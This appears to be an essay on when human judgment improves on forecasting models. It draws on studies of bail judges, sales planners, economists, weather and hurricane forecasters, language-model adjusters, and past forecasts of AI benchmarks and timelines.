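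Some overrides have little to do with accuracy. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Recommendations of leniency raised lenient decisions by 30–40% in marginal cases, possibly because a recommendation changes what a judge stands to lose from a decision. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that judges facing reelection followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote and returned to normal soon after, although they had learned nothing new about the algorithm's accuracy. Misconduct barely changed.

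### Better ways to use what experts know

Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, in *Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (2021), asked experts how much to adjust an algorithm's forecast to account for information that the experts have and the algorithm does not use. They called the answer the private information adjustment. Forecasters usually ask an expert for her own forecast instead, then feed it into the algorithm or average it with the algorithm's forecast.

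This can help because people are inconsistent. Suppose an expert reads the public data with a typical error of two years and estimates the effect of her private information with a typical error of one year. If the errors are independent, her own forecast has a typical error of about 2.2 years (the square root of 2² + 1²). Her adjustment to the algorithm's forecast has only the one-year error, because the algorithm handles the public data. Ibrahim and colleagues proved that asking for the adjustment gives more accurate predictions when people make random errors, and that asking for a full forecast works equally well if the person is perfectly consistent. The gain grows with people's errors in handling the public data and shrinks with their errors about the private information. Experiments with students and online workers supported these predictions.

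For a timeline model, this means asking an expert how much a data shortage that the model leaves out will delay the milestone, rather than when she expects the milestone. Asking for a date invites her to reconsider the whole trend, which the model already covers. The gain may be smaller than in the experiments, because her estimate of the delay could easily be as unreliable as her reading of the trend.

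Another approach is to let the expert forecast freely and have a formula process the result. Goodwin's *Correct or Combine?* (2000) compared three ways of doing this in one laboratory experiment and two field studies, where only the human forecasters knew about special circumstances. One method used the forecasters' past errors to correct their bias, one averaged their forecasts with a statistical forecast, and one did both. Correcting the bias was usually enough, and averaging added little. But correction needs a record of past errors, so averaging is the more practical choice for timelines.

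Some field evidence favors mechanical methods over free adjustment. Armstrong and Collopy cite a study of American state governments in which states that combined forecasts by a formal procedure predicted revenue more accurately than states that weighted them subjectively. The states chose their own procedures, so the better forecasters may simply have preferred formal ones.

In another experiment published in 2000, Goodwin found that forecasters made fewer harmful changes to a statistical forecast when they had to request each change explicitly and give a reason for it. Someone forecasting AI timelines can easily do something similar by writing down, before changing a model's date, what the model omits and how many months that omission should shift the date.

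### Applying these results to AI timelines

All of these studies scored many similar cases within a fairly short time. The bail judges averaged about 600 cases each, and Angelova and colleagues still found their estimates for single judges too imprecise to rank individuals reliably. When there is only one milestone to score, perhaps years away, no comparable study can establish whether a particular AI forecaster resembles the 10% of judges who beat the algorithm or the 90% who did not. A strong record in forecasting competitions is evidence of general skill, but most competition questions resolve soon, so such a record does not show that the forecaster improves on a timeline model.

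The formulas in these studies had also performed well when researchers checked their predictions against outcomes. This was true both of formulas with weights fitted to past cases and of cruder ones, such as Burgess's count of favorable facts. A timeline model may closely fit past measurements of time horizon, but no one has observed the arrival of an Automated Coder and checked the model's date against it. The finding that formulas usually match or beat experts therefore does not show that a timeline model will forecast better than the person who built it.

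Grove and Meehl point out that a formula's inputs can be human judgments, as they were in the electroshock study, and that the question is whether people or a formula should combine them. Since the inputs to timeline models are often guesses, this is a reason to record each guess separately and let the model do the arithmetic. However, Grove and Meehl also cite evidence that formulas with equal weights, or even randomly scrambled ones, do remarkably well when several predictors each point toward the outcome. A timeline model is much more sensitive to its structure, as the five-year effect of Kokotajlo's choice of curve shows, and applying the wrong curve consistently does not correct the date.

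Grove and Meehl argue, in reply to clinicians, that statistics are useful even for a unique case. A patient considering surgery is unique, but she would be foolish not to ask how many patients die on the operating table. This argument requires a group of similar cases to count, and Grove and Meehl acknowledge that choosing one is difficult. Some forecasters might similarly object that statistics from other fields are irrelevant to an event as unusual as the automation of AI research. For a timeline model, the nearest group is earlier technology forecasts, whose subjects differ from the automation of AI research in many ways.

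The lack of a close precedent weakens the case for trusting the model, but it is not evidence that the forecaster's judgment is better. The judges and managers dealt with familiar kinds of cases, and most of the judges still misused their extra information. AI forecasters get less feedback, so they have fewer chances to learn which of their reasons for overriding a model are good.

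## Overrides recorded in business, economic and weather forecasting

Companies, central banks and weather services routinely override computer forecasts, and they usually learn the outcome within days or months. Where they keep both the original and the changed forecast, researchers can score thousands of overrides.

A common score for overrides is forecast value added, the error of an earlier version of a forecast minus the error of a later one. A positive number means the change helped. *Phorecaster365* (2026), a design for a system that forecasts drug sales, keeps four versions for this purpose: a baseline, the machine's forecast, the adjusted forecast and the published one. The same method works for an AI timeline. Suppose a model's median is 2030, the forecaster's all-things-considered median is 2031, the headline date is 2028, and the milestone arrives in 2032. The override reduced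 the error from two years to one, and the headline then raised it to four. A critic who had only the headline could not tell that the forecaster had improved on the model.

### Sales forecasts

*Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) covers more than 60,000 sales forecasts and their outcomes from four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. Software produced the forecasts, and planners could change them before the company used them. *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting* (Fildes and Goodwin, 2007) also draws on interviews with the planners and on the meetings where managers approved the changes.

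Planners changed 75% of the forecasts on average. The food company's planners changed 91%, while the retailer's four forecasters, who had to make over 26,000 forecasts a week, changed about 8%. Many changes were tiny. A consultant told Fildes and Goodwin that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they see early, then tire and accept the rest, so some of the changes probably had little to do with the products.

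At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes cut the average forecast error, measured as a percentage of actual sales, by 3.6 percentage points. That is a modest improvement for the staff time involved, since the drug company alone used about 80 hours a month for review meetings.

Large adjustments usually improved the forecast, while small ones did little or made it worse. Fildes and Goodwin think this is because planners may have to answer to senior managers if a large adjustment turns out to be wrong, so they tend to make one only when they have reliable news about a coming event. Small adjustments are often hedges on news the planner only half believes. The pattern also fits the arithmetic of the broken-leg case, in which an adjustment helps only if the effect is larger than the error in estimating it.

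Downward changes improved accuracy much more than upward ones, and over a third of the upward changes at these three companies went the wrong way. For example, a planner might raise the software's forecast from 600 units to 650 when the company goes on to sell 580. Fildes and Goodwin calculated that removing half of the wrong-way increases would have improved accuracy by 7 points, and that banning all increases would have raised the total gain from 3.6 points to over 20. They calculated this after seeing the outcomes, so another company should expect less from a ban, which they also thought unrealistic for most companies. They found no sign that planners had misjudged when a promotion would take effect, and concluded that the most likely cause was optimism, which colleagues in sales and marketing encouraged.

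Some of the software forecasts were poor, and an override can look good just because the forecast it replaces is bad. Planners at one company never used data more than three years old, and some methods used only the last six months, which is often too little to reveal a pattern.

Increases made by the retailer's planners more than doubled the average percentage error, from 32% to 65%, and 83% of the increases were too large or in the wrong direction. But the planners were often trying to stock enough to cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than to predict sales, so they might raise a forecast of 500 units to 550 and call that the forecast. Aiming high is reasonable if empty shelves cost more than spare stock. However, other managers could mistake the number for expected sales, and the planners had never decided how much risk of running out to accept. Fildes and Goodwin advise forecasters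 to estimate the most likely demand first, then allow for the costs of error in a separate step.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025) tested whether these results held more widely by analyzing about 147,000 forecasts from six studies within a common framework. Overrides typically made forecasts more accurate and less biased for only slightly more than half of the products. Upward overrides were again more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large.

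The reanalysis also found only weak evidence that planners made good use of information the software lacked. They seemed to respond to irrelevant or uninformative cues instead. Fildes and Goodwin (2024) mention in *Judgmental adjustments of computer-based forecasts* that a large error in the previous forecast can prompt changes, a reaction that resembles algorithm aversion. A single large error may be due to chance, in which case a planner who changes next month's forecast because of it is adjusting for noise.

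Accuracy improved when the researchers applied a debiasing procedure to the adjusted forecasts, much as correcting for past bias had worked in Goodwin's experiments. For example, if a planner's increases have usually been twice as large as they should have been, a simple version would halve her next one. This keeps whatever the planner knows and removes some of the optimism. Fildes and Goodwin also want planners to record the reason for every change. In their survey for the earlier study, 69% of companies claimed to do this, but none of the four companies they observed did so effectively.

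### Economic forecasts

Economists who adjust their models are more like AI forecasters than sales planners are, because they make far fewer forecasts. Michael Pedersen reviews the few studies of their overrides in *Judgment in macroeconomic output growth predictions*. A 1990 study by McNees, which used unpublished material, found that judgment generally made forecasts more accurate but that forecasters tended to adjust too much. For example, suppose a model forecasts growth of 2%, an economist raises the forecast to 3%, and growth turns out to be 2.6%. Her override cut the error from 0.6 points to 0.4, but an adjustment half as large would have cut it to 0.1.

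Galvão, Garratt and Mitchell (2021) studied density forecasts, which, like timeline models, give a probability for every possible outcome. They found that judgment tended to improve these forecasts at short horizons and when uncertainty was unusually high. AI timelines are unusually uncertain, but many of them look much further ahead than short-horizon economic forecasts.

Pedersen's own study is less favorable to judgment. He used forecasts of US economic growth that economists reported to Bloomberg from 2000 to 2022. The economists forecast growth for the quarter that had just ended, before each of the government's three estimates for that quarter. Pedersen could not see their models, so he used their median forecast as the baseline and counted any departure from it as judgment.

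Only 19% of the economists were more accurate than the median for the first estimate, 12% for the second and 24% for the third. Economists also tended to stay on the same side of the median across all three estimates, and about 10% of a departure from the median for the first estimate carried over to the next quarter. An economist responding only to new information would have no reason to lean the same way each time.

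Pedersen acknowledges that the median is an imperfect stand-in for a model because it already contains everyone's judgment. It also averages out the mistakes of about 70 people, so it is harder to beat than most individual models would be. His result shows that economists who disagree with their colleagues are usually less accurate than the group, but not that they would have been more accurate if they had published their models' output unchanged.

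The persistence is a useful warning for AI forecasters. Someone who pushes back the forecast date each time a timeline model is updated probably holds a standing belief that the model omits, such as that AI companies will run short of data. She should add that belief to the model as an input, so that others can dispute the size of its effect.

In 2024 Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed forecasting at the Bank of England and found that it combined its models with "substantial" judgment. According to *Forecasting for monetary policy* (Coroneo, 2025), his review warned that ad hoc adjustments can hide deeper faults in the forecasting system and recommended detailed records of every adjustment. Coroneo found that the bank's inflation forecasts beat standard statistical benchmarks and did about as well as those of professional forecasters. But she scored the finished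 forecasts, so her result does not show whether the judgment helped.

When Norway's central bank, Norges Bank, changes its forecast of its own interest rate, it publishes how much each factor contributed, including "judgement". According to MNI's *NORGES BANK*, a news item on the bank's December 2024 report, stronger domestic demand did the most to raise the forecast path. The models implied that the rate might have to stay at 4.5% a little longer than the bank had planned. The bank kept its plan to start cutting in the first quarter of 2025, so its judgement factor was negative over the whole forecast period. The breakdown let readers see the direction of the override and which other factors it outweighed.

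Unlike an AI timeline forecaster, Norges Bank sets the rate it is forecasting, so its judgment factor is partly a statement of intent. Its record is mostly good for quantities it does not set directly. *A statistical analysis of Norges Bank's forecasts* (Hagelund and Husabø, 2022) found that the bank's forecasts from 1998 to 2019 were generally better than those of simple models, especially in the short run. However, its forecasts of wages and underlying inflation were too high one and two years ahead, and a simple "random walk" model forecast the exchange rate better. These scores, too, are for finished forecasts that combine model and judgment.

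### Weather forecasts

Weather services score the same kinds of forecast year after year, so their records show how the value of overrides changes as models improve. *Precipitation and Temperature Forecast Performance at the Weather Prediction Center* (Novak, Bailey and colleagues, 2014) examines a US government center whose forecasters start from computer guidance and change it. Over two decades, the forecasters' next-day predictions of heavy rain scored 20–40% better than those of the two main American models. They scored 5–15% better than the stronger European model, which the center added to the comparison in 2008.

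As in the sales studies, larger changes improved forecasts more. When forecasters made small changes to an automated temperature forecast, they cut its error by about 5%. Changes of 8°F (4.4°C) or more were rare, but they usually moved the forecast in the right direction and cut its error by about 15%.

Forecasters lost this advantage when Novak and colleagues compared them with better guidance. In 2012, an automated method that combined several models and corrected their usual errors predicted heavy rain as well as the forecasters did. A corrected European forecast beat them at predicting maximum temperatures five to seven days ahead. Some of the forecasters' improvement had therefore come from correcting systematic errors, which software could do as well. Their lead over automated temperature forecasts had shrunk over 30 years, although it grew again after 2004, when they began using a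 tool that let them weight several models.

Later comparisons gave similar results. Mass (2018), a meteorologist, cited US National Weather Service figures in which an automated blend of models predicted temperature at least as well as forecasters did up to a week ahead. *Streamlining the graphical forecast process* (Just and Foley, 2020) reports that automated forecasts in Australia were about as good as the official ones and often changed less from one issue to the next. In response, the Australian weather service made the automated forecast standard for three to seven days ahead. Forecasters now change it only where it has known weaknesses and the weather would seriously affect the public, and they record their reasons each time.

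Hurricanes are a harder test because they are rare and dangerous, and specialists at the US National Hurricane Center forecast them. In 2024 the center's official forecasts of the paths of Atlantic storms set accuracy records at every forecast range, according to *Forecast Verification Report 2024 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi and Martinez, 2025). The next year its forecasters began using AI weather models. The table compares their forecasts from that season with the best automated ones, using results from *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026). Consensus aids are automated combinations of several models.

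| Official forecast, 2025 | Against the main consensus aids | Against Google DeepMind's AI model |
|---|---|---|
| Path, Atlantic | Better | Slightly worse up to 3 days ahead |
| Path, eastern Pacific | Better 2 to 5 days ahead | Worse 2 to 5 days ahead |
| Wind speed, Atlantic | Slightly better | Better at 12 hours and 4 days, otherwise about equal |

Official forecasts had an inconsistent advantage over consensus aids. Over the 2023 to 2025 seasons, official forecasts of Atlantic storm paths were about as accurate as the aids.

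The gap between people and the AI model then widened. By September 6, 2026, DeepMind's model was beating the official forecasts of storm paths by as much as 30% five days ahead, according to *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition* (2026), an article by a hurricane specialist at Local 10, a Florida television station. On wind speed it only matched the official forecasts, and the most accurate forecasts came from a consensus aid that corrects for its component models' biases.

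Some of the official forecasters' shortfall is deliberate. When a model's predicted path jumps, they move their own forecast gradually, because officials planning an evacuation need a steady forecast. For Hurricane Lowell, which passed Hawaii in September 2026, DeepMind's forecasts had the smallest errors overall but swung back and forth, while the official path shifted steadily east. A forecaster may be right to hold back a revision for the public's sake, but the date or path she publishes is then no longer her best estimate.

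Rapid intensification is a rise in a storm's wind speed of at least 30 knots within a day. Cangialosi and colleagues found that, from 2023 to 2025, forecasters caught more of these episodes than the models available to them at the time. Forecasters also had a higher critical success index, which is the number of correct warnings divided by the number of episodes that were predicted or occurred, and so penalizes both false alarms and misses. In theory, overrides should help in rare cases like these, where mistakes do the most harm.

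That lead may not last. Local 10's *AI weather models changing the hurricane forecast game* (2026) reported that in 2025 DeepMind's system was the best automated predictor of rapid intensification two to three days ahead, though it did poorly at shorter range.

Forecasters also write discussions explaining their reasoning, and these contain useful information. *Quantifying the added value of human forecaster discussions for tropical cyclone intensity* (Azizi, Tam and colleagues, 2026) trained models on 13 measurements of each storm and its surroundings, with and without the text of the discussions. Adding the text cut the average error of 24-hour wind forecasts for 2022–2023 storms by 10%, from 9.89 to 8.90 knots.

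The gain can't be credited to human judgment alone, because the forecasters had seen other models' output, which the 13 measurements did not include, and they issued each discussion at least three hours after those measurements were taken. Still, a recorded explanation lets others extract what an expert knows without accepting her final number.

### Language models as the adjusters

*JudgeCast* (Kwon, Jeong and Lee, 2026) tested whether a language model could do the planner's job of adjusting forecasts. A forecasting model first extended a series, such as electricity prices, from its own past values. The language model, GPT-5 mini, rated the expected effect of each outside factor, such as a promotion or the weather, on a five-step scale from strongly downward to strongly upward before choosing a number to add to the forecast.

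Once the outcome was known, the language model generated four alternative sets of ratings, and the system tested which of these or the original would have led to the best adjustment. It stored the best set as a lesson for later forecasts only if that adjustment beat the unadjusted forecast. On seven datasets, the method's squared error averaged 16.7% lower than that of the strongest competing method and was 6–29% lower than that of the unadjusted forecasts.

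The comparison with the unadjusted forecasts favors the language model, because the forecasting model saw only the past of the series, while the language model also saw the outside factors. Giving the forecasting model the same information might have produced part of the gain. Kwon and colleagues also caution that an adjustment can reduce the error even if the ratings behind it are incorrect. If rain and a promotion push sales in opposite directions, the total is not enough to determine how strong each effect was.

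*Bridging the Last Mile of Time Series Forecasting with LLM Agents* (Liao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system, built by staff at the travel company Trip.com and tested on daily ticket sales for one Chinese air route. The language model could edit a copy of the baseline forecast but not the baseline itself, and it had to log a reason, evidence and a confidence level for every change. It was instructed to leave the forecast alone if the baseline already reflected an event, which guards against counting the event twice.

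During the Spring Festival holiday, the system's average error was 88% below the baseline's and 80% below that of Prophet, a standard forecasting program that had holiday information. The language model had looked up sales during the previous year's festival and used them as a guide.

Over the full 126 days, however, the system's average error was 186 tickets a day in the study's rescaled units, against 183 for Prophet, although the system did better on all four holidays. The figures imply that on the 106 days outside the holiday periods, its error was about a third larger than Prophet's and almost the same as the baseline's. The language model had corrected the holiday forecasts but left a baseline weaker than Prophet in place for the rest of the period.

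Liao and colleagues also had the system write down lessons after each week's results. In the second week, the version with these lessons did slightly worse than the version without them, with an average error of 176 against 172. In the third week it did much better, at 60 against 93. One week's error is weak evidence about the next week's, and two weeks on one route are too few to show that the memory works.

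Language models' forecasts can also change from run to run. *The Corroboration Illusion* (2026) ran the same small language model twice on the same questions, changing only the random seed. The model's probabilities moved by 0.06 on average, and 12% of its predictions flipped, even though each forecast was the median of five attempts. If a language model moves an AI milestone's probability from 50% to 55%, the change may be noise. A forecaster can check this by running the model several times without new evidence.

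Language models may also share human forecasters' mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found a correlation of 0.87 between the patterns of the models' forecasting errors and those of human forecasters before ChatGPT's release, which suggests that the models learned the errors from human writing. The correlation fell to −0.28 for forecasts made after the release, possibly because people had learned to correct for the models' biases. A forecaster who asks a language model to check her AI timeline may therefore get an answer that repeats her own errors, and its agreement would make her more confident without giving her new evidence.

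*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) describes tests in which GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro extended artificial series of numbers. Their short-term forecasts were close to the best possible, but their longer-term ones had biases like those of people, which is the weakness that matters most for timelines. These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Even so, good results on next week's ticket sales are little evidence that a language model can adjust a forecast that runs for years.

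### What carries over to AI timelines

The most successful overrides in sales and temperature forecasting were large and infrequent, but an AI forecaster should not take the size of a change as a sign that it is good. A sales planner hears about a large mistake within weeks, while someone who moves an AI milestone by five years may wait five years to find out whether she was right, so fear of embarrassment does less to restrain her. She can partly make up for this by including in her written reason for the change what she would expect to see within a year if she were right.

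Weather forecasters showed much less skill when compared with a corrected combination of models than with a single raw model. The fair test of an override in an AI timeline forecast is likewise whether it improves on the best automated forecast available, such as an average of several timeline models corrected for known errors. Averaging cannot correct an error that all the models share, and timeline models that rely on the same time-horizon data are likely to share some.

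An AI timeline forecaster can make a mistake much like the retailer's. She may publish an early date because people who prepare too late would suffer more than people who prepare too early. This is a sensible way to choose a planning date, as it was to order 550 units when expected sales were 500, but it misleads readers who take that date for the median. She can avoid the confusion by publishing both dates, with the probability that the milestone arrives before each.

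Nobody can yet correct a forecast of the Automated Coder's arrival for bias, but a forecaster can keep a record of her adjustments to forecasts of quantities that AI researchers measure every few months, such as time horizons or coding uplift. If those adjustments keep overshooting, she has a reason to make a smaller adjustment to the Automated Coder's forecast arrival date as well.

The finding that increases to sales forecasts did worse than decreases does not apply directly to AI timelines, because higher and lower sales do not correspond to earlier and later dates. The increases most likely did worse because they moved forecasts toward what the company hoped for. Someone who fears AI hopes for a later milestone, while someone whose company depends on it hopes for an earlier one. A forecaster applying this lesson should ask which date she would rather believe, and require stronger evidence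 before moving the forecast toward it.

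## How judgment and trend lines have done at forecasting AI progress

Forecasters of AI progress have a track record too, but only on questions that resolve within a few years. Most of these questions are about the score the best AI system will reach by a given date on a benchmark, a fixed set of test problems. Nobody can yet score forecasts of when general AI will arrive, although enough time has passed to start checking some of the older ones against events.

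### Benchmark scores

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at Berkeley, set up a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. Two of its questions were about MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the MATH problems. Forecasters expected the best score to reach 13% by June 2022, but it reached 50%. On MMLU they expected 57%, and the best score was 68%.

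The Forecasting Research Institute asked about both tests in its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran for four months in 2022. The participants were 80 superforecasters, who had outstanding records on geopolitical questions, and 89 experts on AI, nuclear war, pandemics and other subjects. They made forecasts, tried to persuade one another and revised their numbers. The table gives the probabilities they assigned to the actual outcomes of four AI questions, as reported in the institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

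| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts in the field |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a reading test with long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

All four errors were in the same direction. If the questions had been unrelated, the superforecasters' forecasts would have implied about a 1 in 32,000 chance of all four outcomes, and the experts' forecasts about 1 in 500. But rapid progress in language models drove all four results, so they are closer to one large surprise than to four separate ones.

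The participants were too optimistic about energy technology. They expected green hydrogen to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to capture 30 to 60 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Correcting for a general tendency to underestimate new technology would have made these forecasts worse.

The institute also compared the participants with two mechanical rules on all 38 resolved questions. One rule assumed no change, and the other extended the current trend. Individual superforecasters and experts did not beat either rule. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, and there is weak evidence that it beat the no-change rule, but it did not beat the trend line. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned rare events that did not happen or quantities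 that move slowly.

### Forecasts for 2025 and 2026

Forecasters did much better on the benchmarks of 2025. Around the start of that year, the newsletter AI Digest collected predictions from 421 people, most of them junior AI professionals. Half of the group expected machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the group's median forecasts with the results.

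| Question | Start of 2025 | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research tasks; human experts score 1) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 72% | 88% | 81% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 73% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 41% |
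| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $6.4 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

The benchmark forecasts had modest errors, some too high and some too low. The largest was on Cybench, where some respondents seem to have relied on their view that the test was hard instead of extending its existing trend. The revenue forecasts were further off. The survey gave respondents an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, but that explains only part of the error. Many of them extrapolated growth of two or three times a year, which would have given at most $19 billion even from the correct starting figure. Revenue actually grew 4.8 times, faster than the trend they extrapolated.

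Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third of the 421, reviewed her own answers on the blog Planned Obsolescence. She had somewhat overestimated benchmark scores and greatly underestimated revenue, whereas the common view is that people underestimate benchmark scores and overestimate usefulness.

Forecasts for 2026 have again been too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel regularly surveys AI scientists, economists, superforecasters and members of the public. In late 2025 it asked about the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert expected a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030, according to *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% soon after the survey closed. However, a reader pointed out that the set contained only 15 problems,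 so GPT-5.2 had solved five. Earlier models had solved three between them, though none had solved more than one. Some of the miss was noise because the test was so small.

When the survey opened on April 20, 2026, METR's time horizon at an 80% success rate stood at 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that the panel's experts gave a median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of the year, and its superforecasters 3.5. On May 8, before the survey closed, METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

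A trend line would have helped here only with the right doubling time. Starting from 1.5 hours in late April, METR's 7-month doubling time for 2019–2025 gives about 3.4 hours by the end of December. The 3.5-month doubling time measured from 2024 on gives almost 8 hours. The experts' median matches the slower trend, though they may not have used it to make their forecasts.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI timelines, identified the same mistake in his own forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) explains that it was unclear in early 2025 whether the faster trend would last, so he often forecast halfway between the two trends. Progress then stayed on the faster one. Averaging was a sensible response to his doubt, since it follows from the mixture formula, and a single bad outcome does not show that his weights were wrong.

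Todd also had not fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%. A score that goes from 2% to 4% in six months can be extrapolated to 8% a year later by adding two points every half-year, or to 16% by doubling it every half-year. Todd forecast 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was more than most of the panel expected, but the best score had reached 94% by September.

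Mathematics produced the largest errors. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which over 1,000 AI researchers gave a median estimate of about 2054 for when AI would solve a famous open problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem. In 2025, according to Sarma and colleagues, a quarter of the expert panel gave AI an 81% chance of solving a Millennium problem by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. Todd gave a 7% chance that AI would solve one by the end of 2027. According to Todd, AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years.

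In Todd's scoring, superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, AI experts did better, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. What company leaders expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months. Most forecasters were right that AI would have little effect on GDP or employment by now. These forecasts all cover the same few years, when progress sped up, so they are weaker evidence of a lasting bias than the same number of forecasts spread over different periods would be.

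### Forecasters and a model run on their own inputs

In the tournament, judgment and a model produced different forecasts even when they started from the same numbers. Epoch AI released its Direct Approach model in May 2023. The model estimates how much computation it would take to train transformative AI, using scaling laws, which describe how an AI system improves as its developers train it with more computation. It then projects when developers will be able to afford that much, given growth in spending and in the efficiency of algorithms.

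Hadshar, working with the Forecasting Research Institute, replaced the spending and algorithm figures in Epoch's model with the tournament participants' forecasts and left the rest unchanged. The participants had also directly estimated the chance of transformative AI by 2070. The table gives growth rates as 80% ranges for Epoch and 90% ranges for the participants.

| | Epoch's inputs | Superforecasters' inputs | Experts' inputs |
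|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly growth in spending on a training run | 34–91% | 6–11% | 6–20% |
| Yearly gain in the efficiency of algorithms | 62–347% | 23–58% | 41–70% |
| Model's median date | 2036 | 2065 | 2052 |
| Model's chance of arrival by 2070 | 76% | 53% | 65% |
| Chance by 2070 when asked directly | – | 3.75% | 16% |

The participants' cautious inputs moved the model's median 16 to 29 years later than Epoch's, and the probabilities they gave directly were far lower than the model's. The mixture formula shows how little they must have trusted the model. The superforecasters' direct answer was 3.75%, compared with 53% from the model, so their weight on the model could be at most 0.07 (3.75/53), even if they thought transformative AI had no chance of arriving by 2070 unless the model was adequate. For the experts the limit is 0.25.

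A low weight on the model might be reasonable. Transformative AI here means that the world economy grows by more than 15% in one year, and the model estimates only when developers could train a system capable of causing that. Regulation, slow adoption or a shortage of factories could prevent the growth. But a superforecaster would have to be about 93% sure that some such obstacle would prevent it, or that the model was wrong in some other way. The tournament closed before the model's release, so the participants were not knowingly rejecting it, and they had not chosen its other inputs. About a third of those counted as experts here also worked in fields outside AI and existential risk.

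The direct answers were not very stable either. During the tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.75% chance of such growth by 2100, lower than the 3.75% for 2070 in the follow-up survey, even though 2100 allows 30 more years. When an override is this large, a forecaster should be able to name the factor the model leaves out and say how likely it is to prevent the milestone.

### Forecasts based on computing power

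Compute-based forecasts, which AI Futures Project reviewed in December 2025, are much older than the Direct Approach. Early forecasters estimated how many operations per second the human brain performs and predicted that general AI would arrive when computers could match it. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec predicted 2010, and in 1999 he changed this to 2040. Around 2000 the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the AI researcher Shane Legg each predicted the late 2020s.

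Cotra's 2020 report on "biological anchors" estimated how much computation it would take to train a brain, not just to run one. It also counted improvements in algorithms as extra computation, and its median date was 2050. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model added the effect of AI speeding up AI research and predicted 2040 with his original settings. When others updated his model for the actual growth in computation and algorithms, the median moved to the late 2020s or early 2030s.

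The AI Futures Project thinks this method has a surprisingly good record, especially as used by Moravec, Kurzweil and Legg, but it is too early to say so. Moravec's first date was too early, and if general AI arrives in 2028, his second will have been 12 years too late. Kurzweil's and Legg's forecasts will prove accurate only if general AI arrives soon, which is the question at issue. People also remember them partly because their dates now look plausible, and may have forgotten others whose similar calculations gave worse answers.

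The components of these forecasts are easier to check than the dates. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, checked them in a retrospective quoted in a reader's comment under *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*. He wrote that Cotra and Davidson came close on spending and the price of computation, but assumed that algorithmic efficiency would grow about 30% a year when it actually grew about 200%. Over five years, 30% growth multiplies efficiency by about 3.7 and 200% growth multiplies it by 243, a 65-fold difference in effective computation.

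Cotra's figure came mainly from one paper about AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. Researchers had already made most of the easy gains on that task, so the figure underestimated progress on harder ones. Cotra had said this was the input she was least sure of. She chose to round the rate down when someone else might have rounded it up, and that judgment made the error worse. The tournament's question about algorithms also measured progress against AlexNet, which may partly explain the participants' low numbers. They could have answered the question well and still given the Direct Approach a bad input.

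### How a survey's wording moves the date

Surveys ask for arrival dates directly, so their results depend on how they frame the question. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the largest, which reached 2,778 researchers in 2023. Its median forecasts for when AI could do all tasks and all occupations were 2047 and 2116, respectively. This gap is hard to defend, since an occupation consists of tasks. Slow adoption should not explain it, because AI Impacts, which ran the survey, told respondents to "think feasibility, not adoption".

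The survey also asked half the respondents how many years it would take to reach a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of the milestone, and the other half how likely the milestone was to exist in 10, 20 and 40 years. A person with settled beliefs would describe the same distribution either way, but the AI Futures Project notes that the results differed hugely. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve to each of the 1,714 answers to the question about tasks and averaged the curves to get 2047, whereas the same procedure had given 2060 a year earlier. Experts can hardly have learned enough in one year to justify a 13-year change, though the release of ChatGPT between the two surveys surprised many of them.

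AI Impacts' *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines* recommends reporting two points on the distribution and leaving out the median. It reports that researchers give a 20% chance that automating all tasks or occupations will be feasible by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. If a forecaster uses a survey median as the alternative in a mixture, choosing 2047 or 2116 as that median can matter more than how much weight she gives the survey.

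### Grading *AI 2027*

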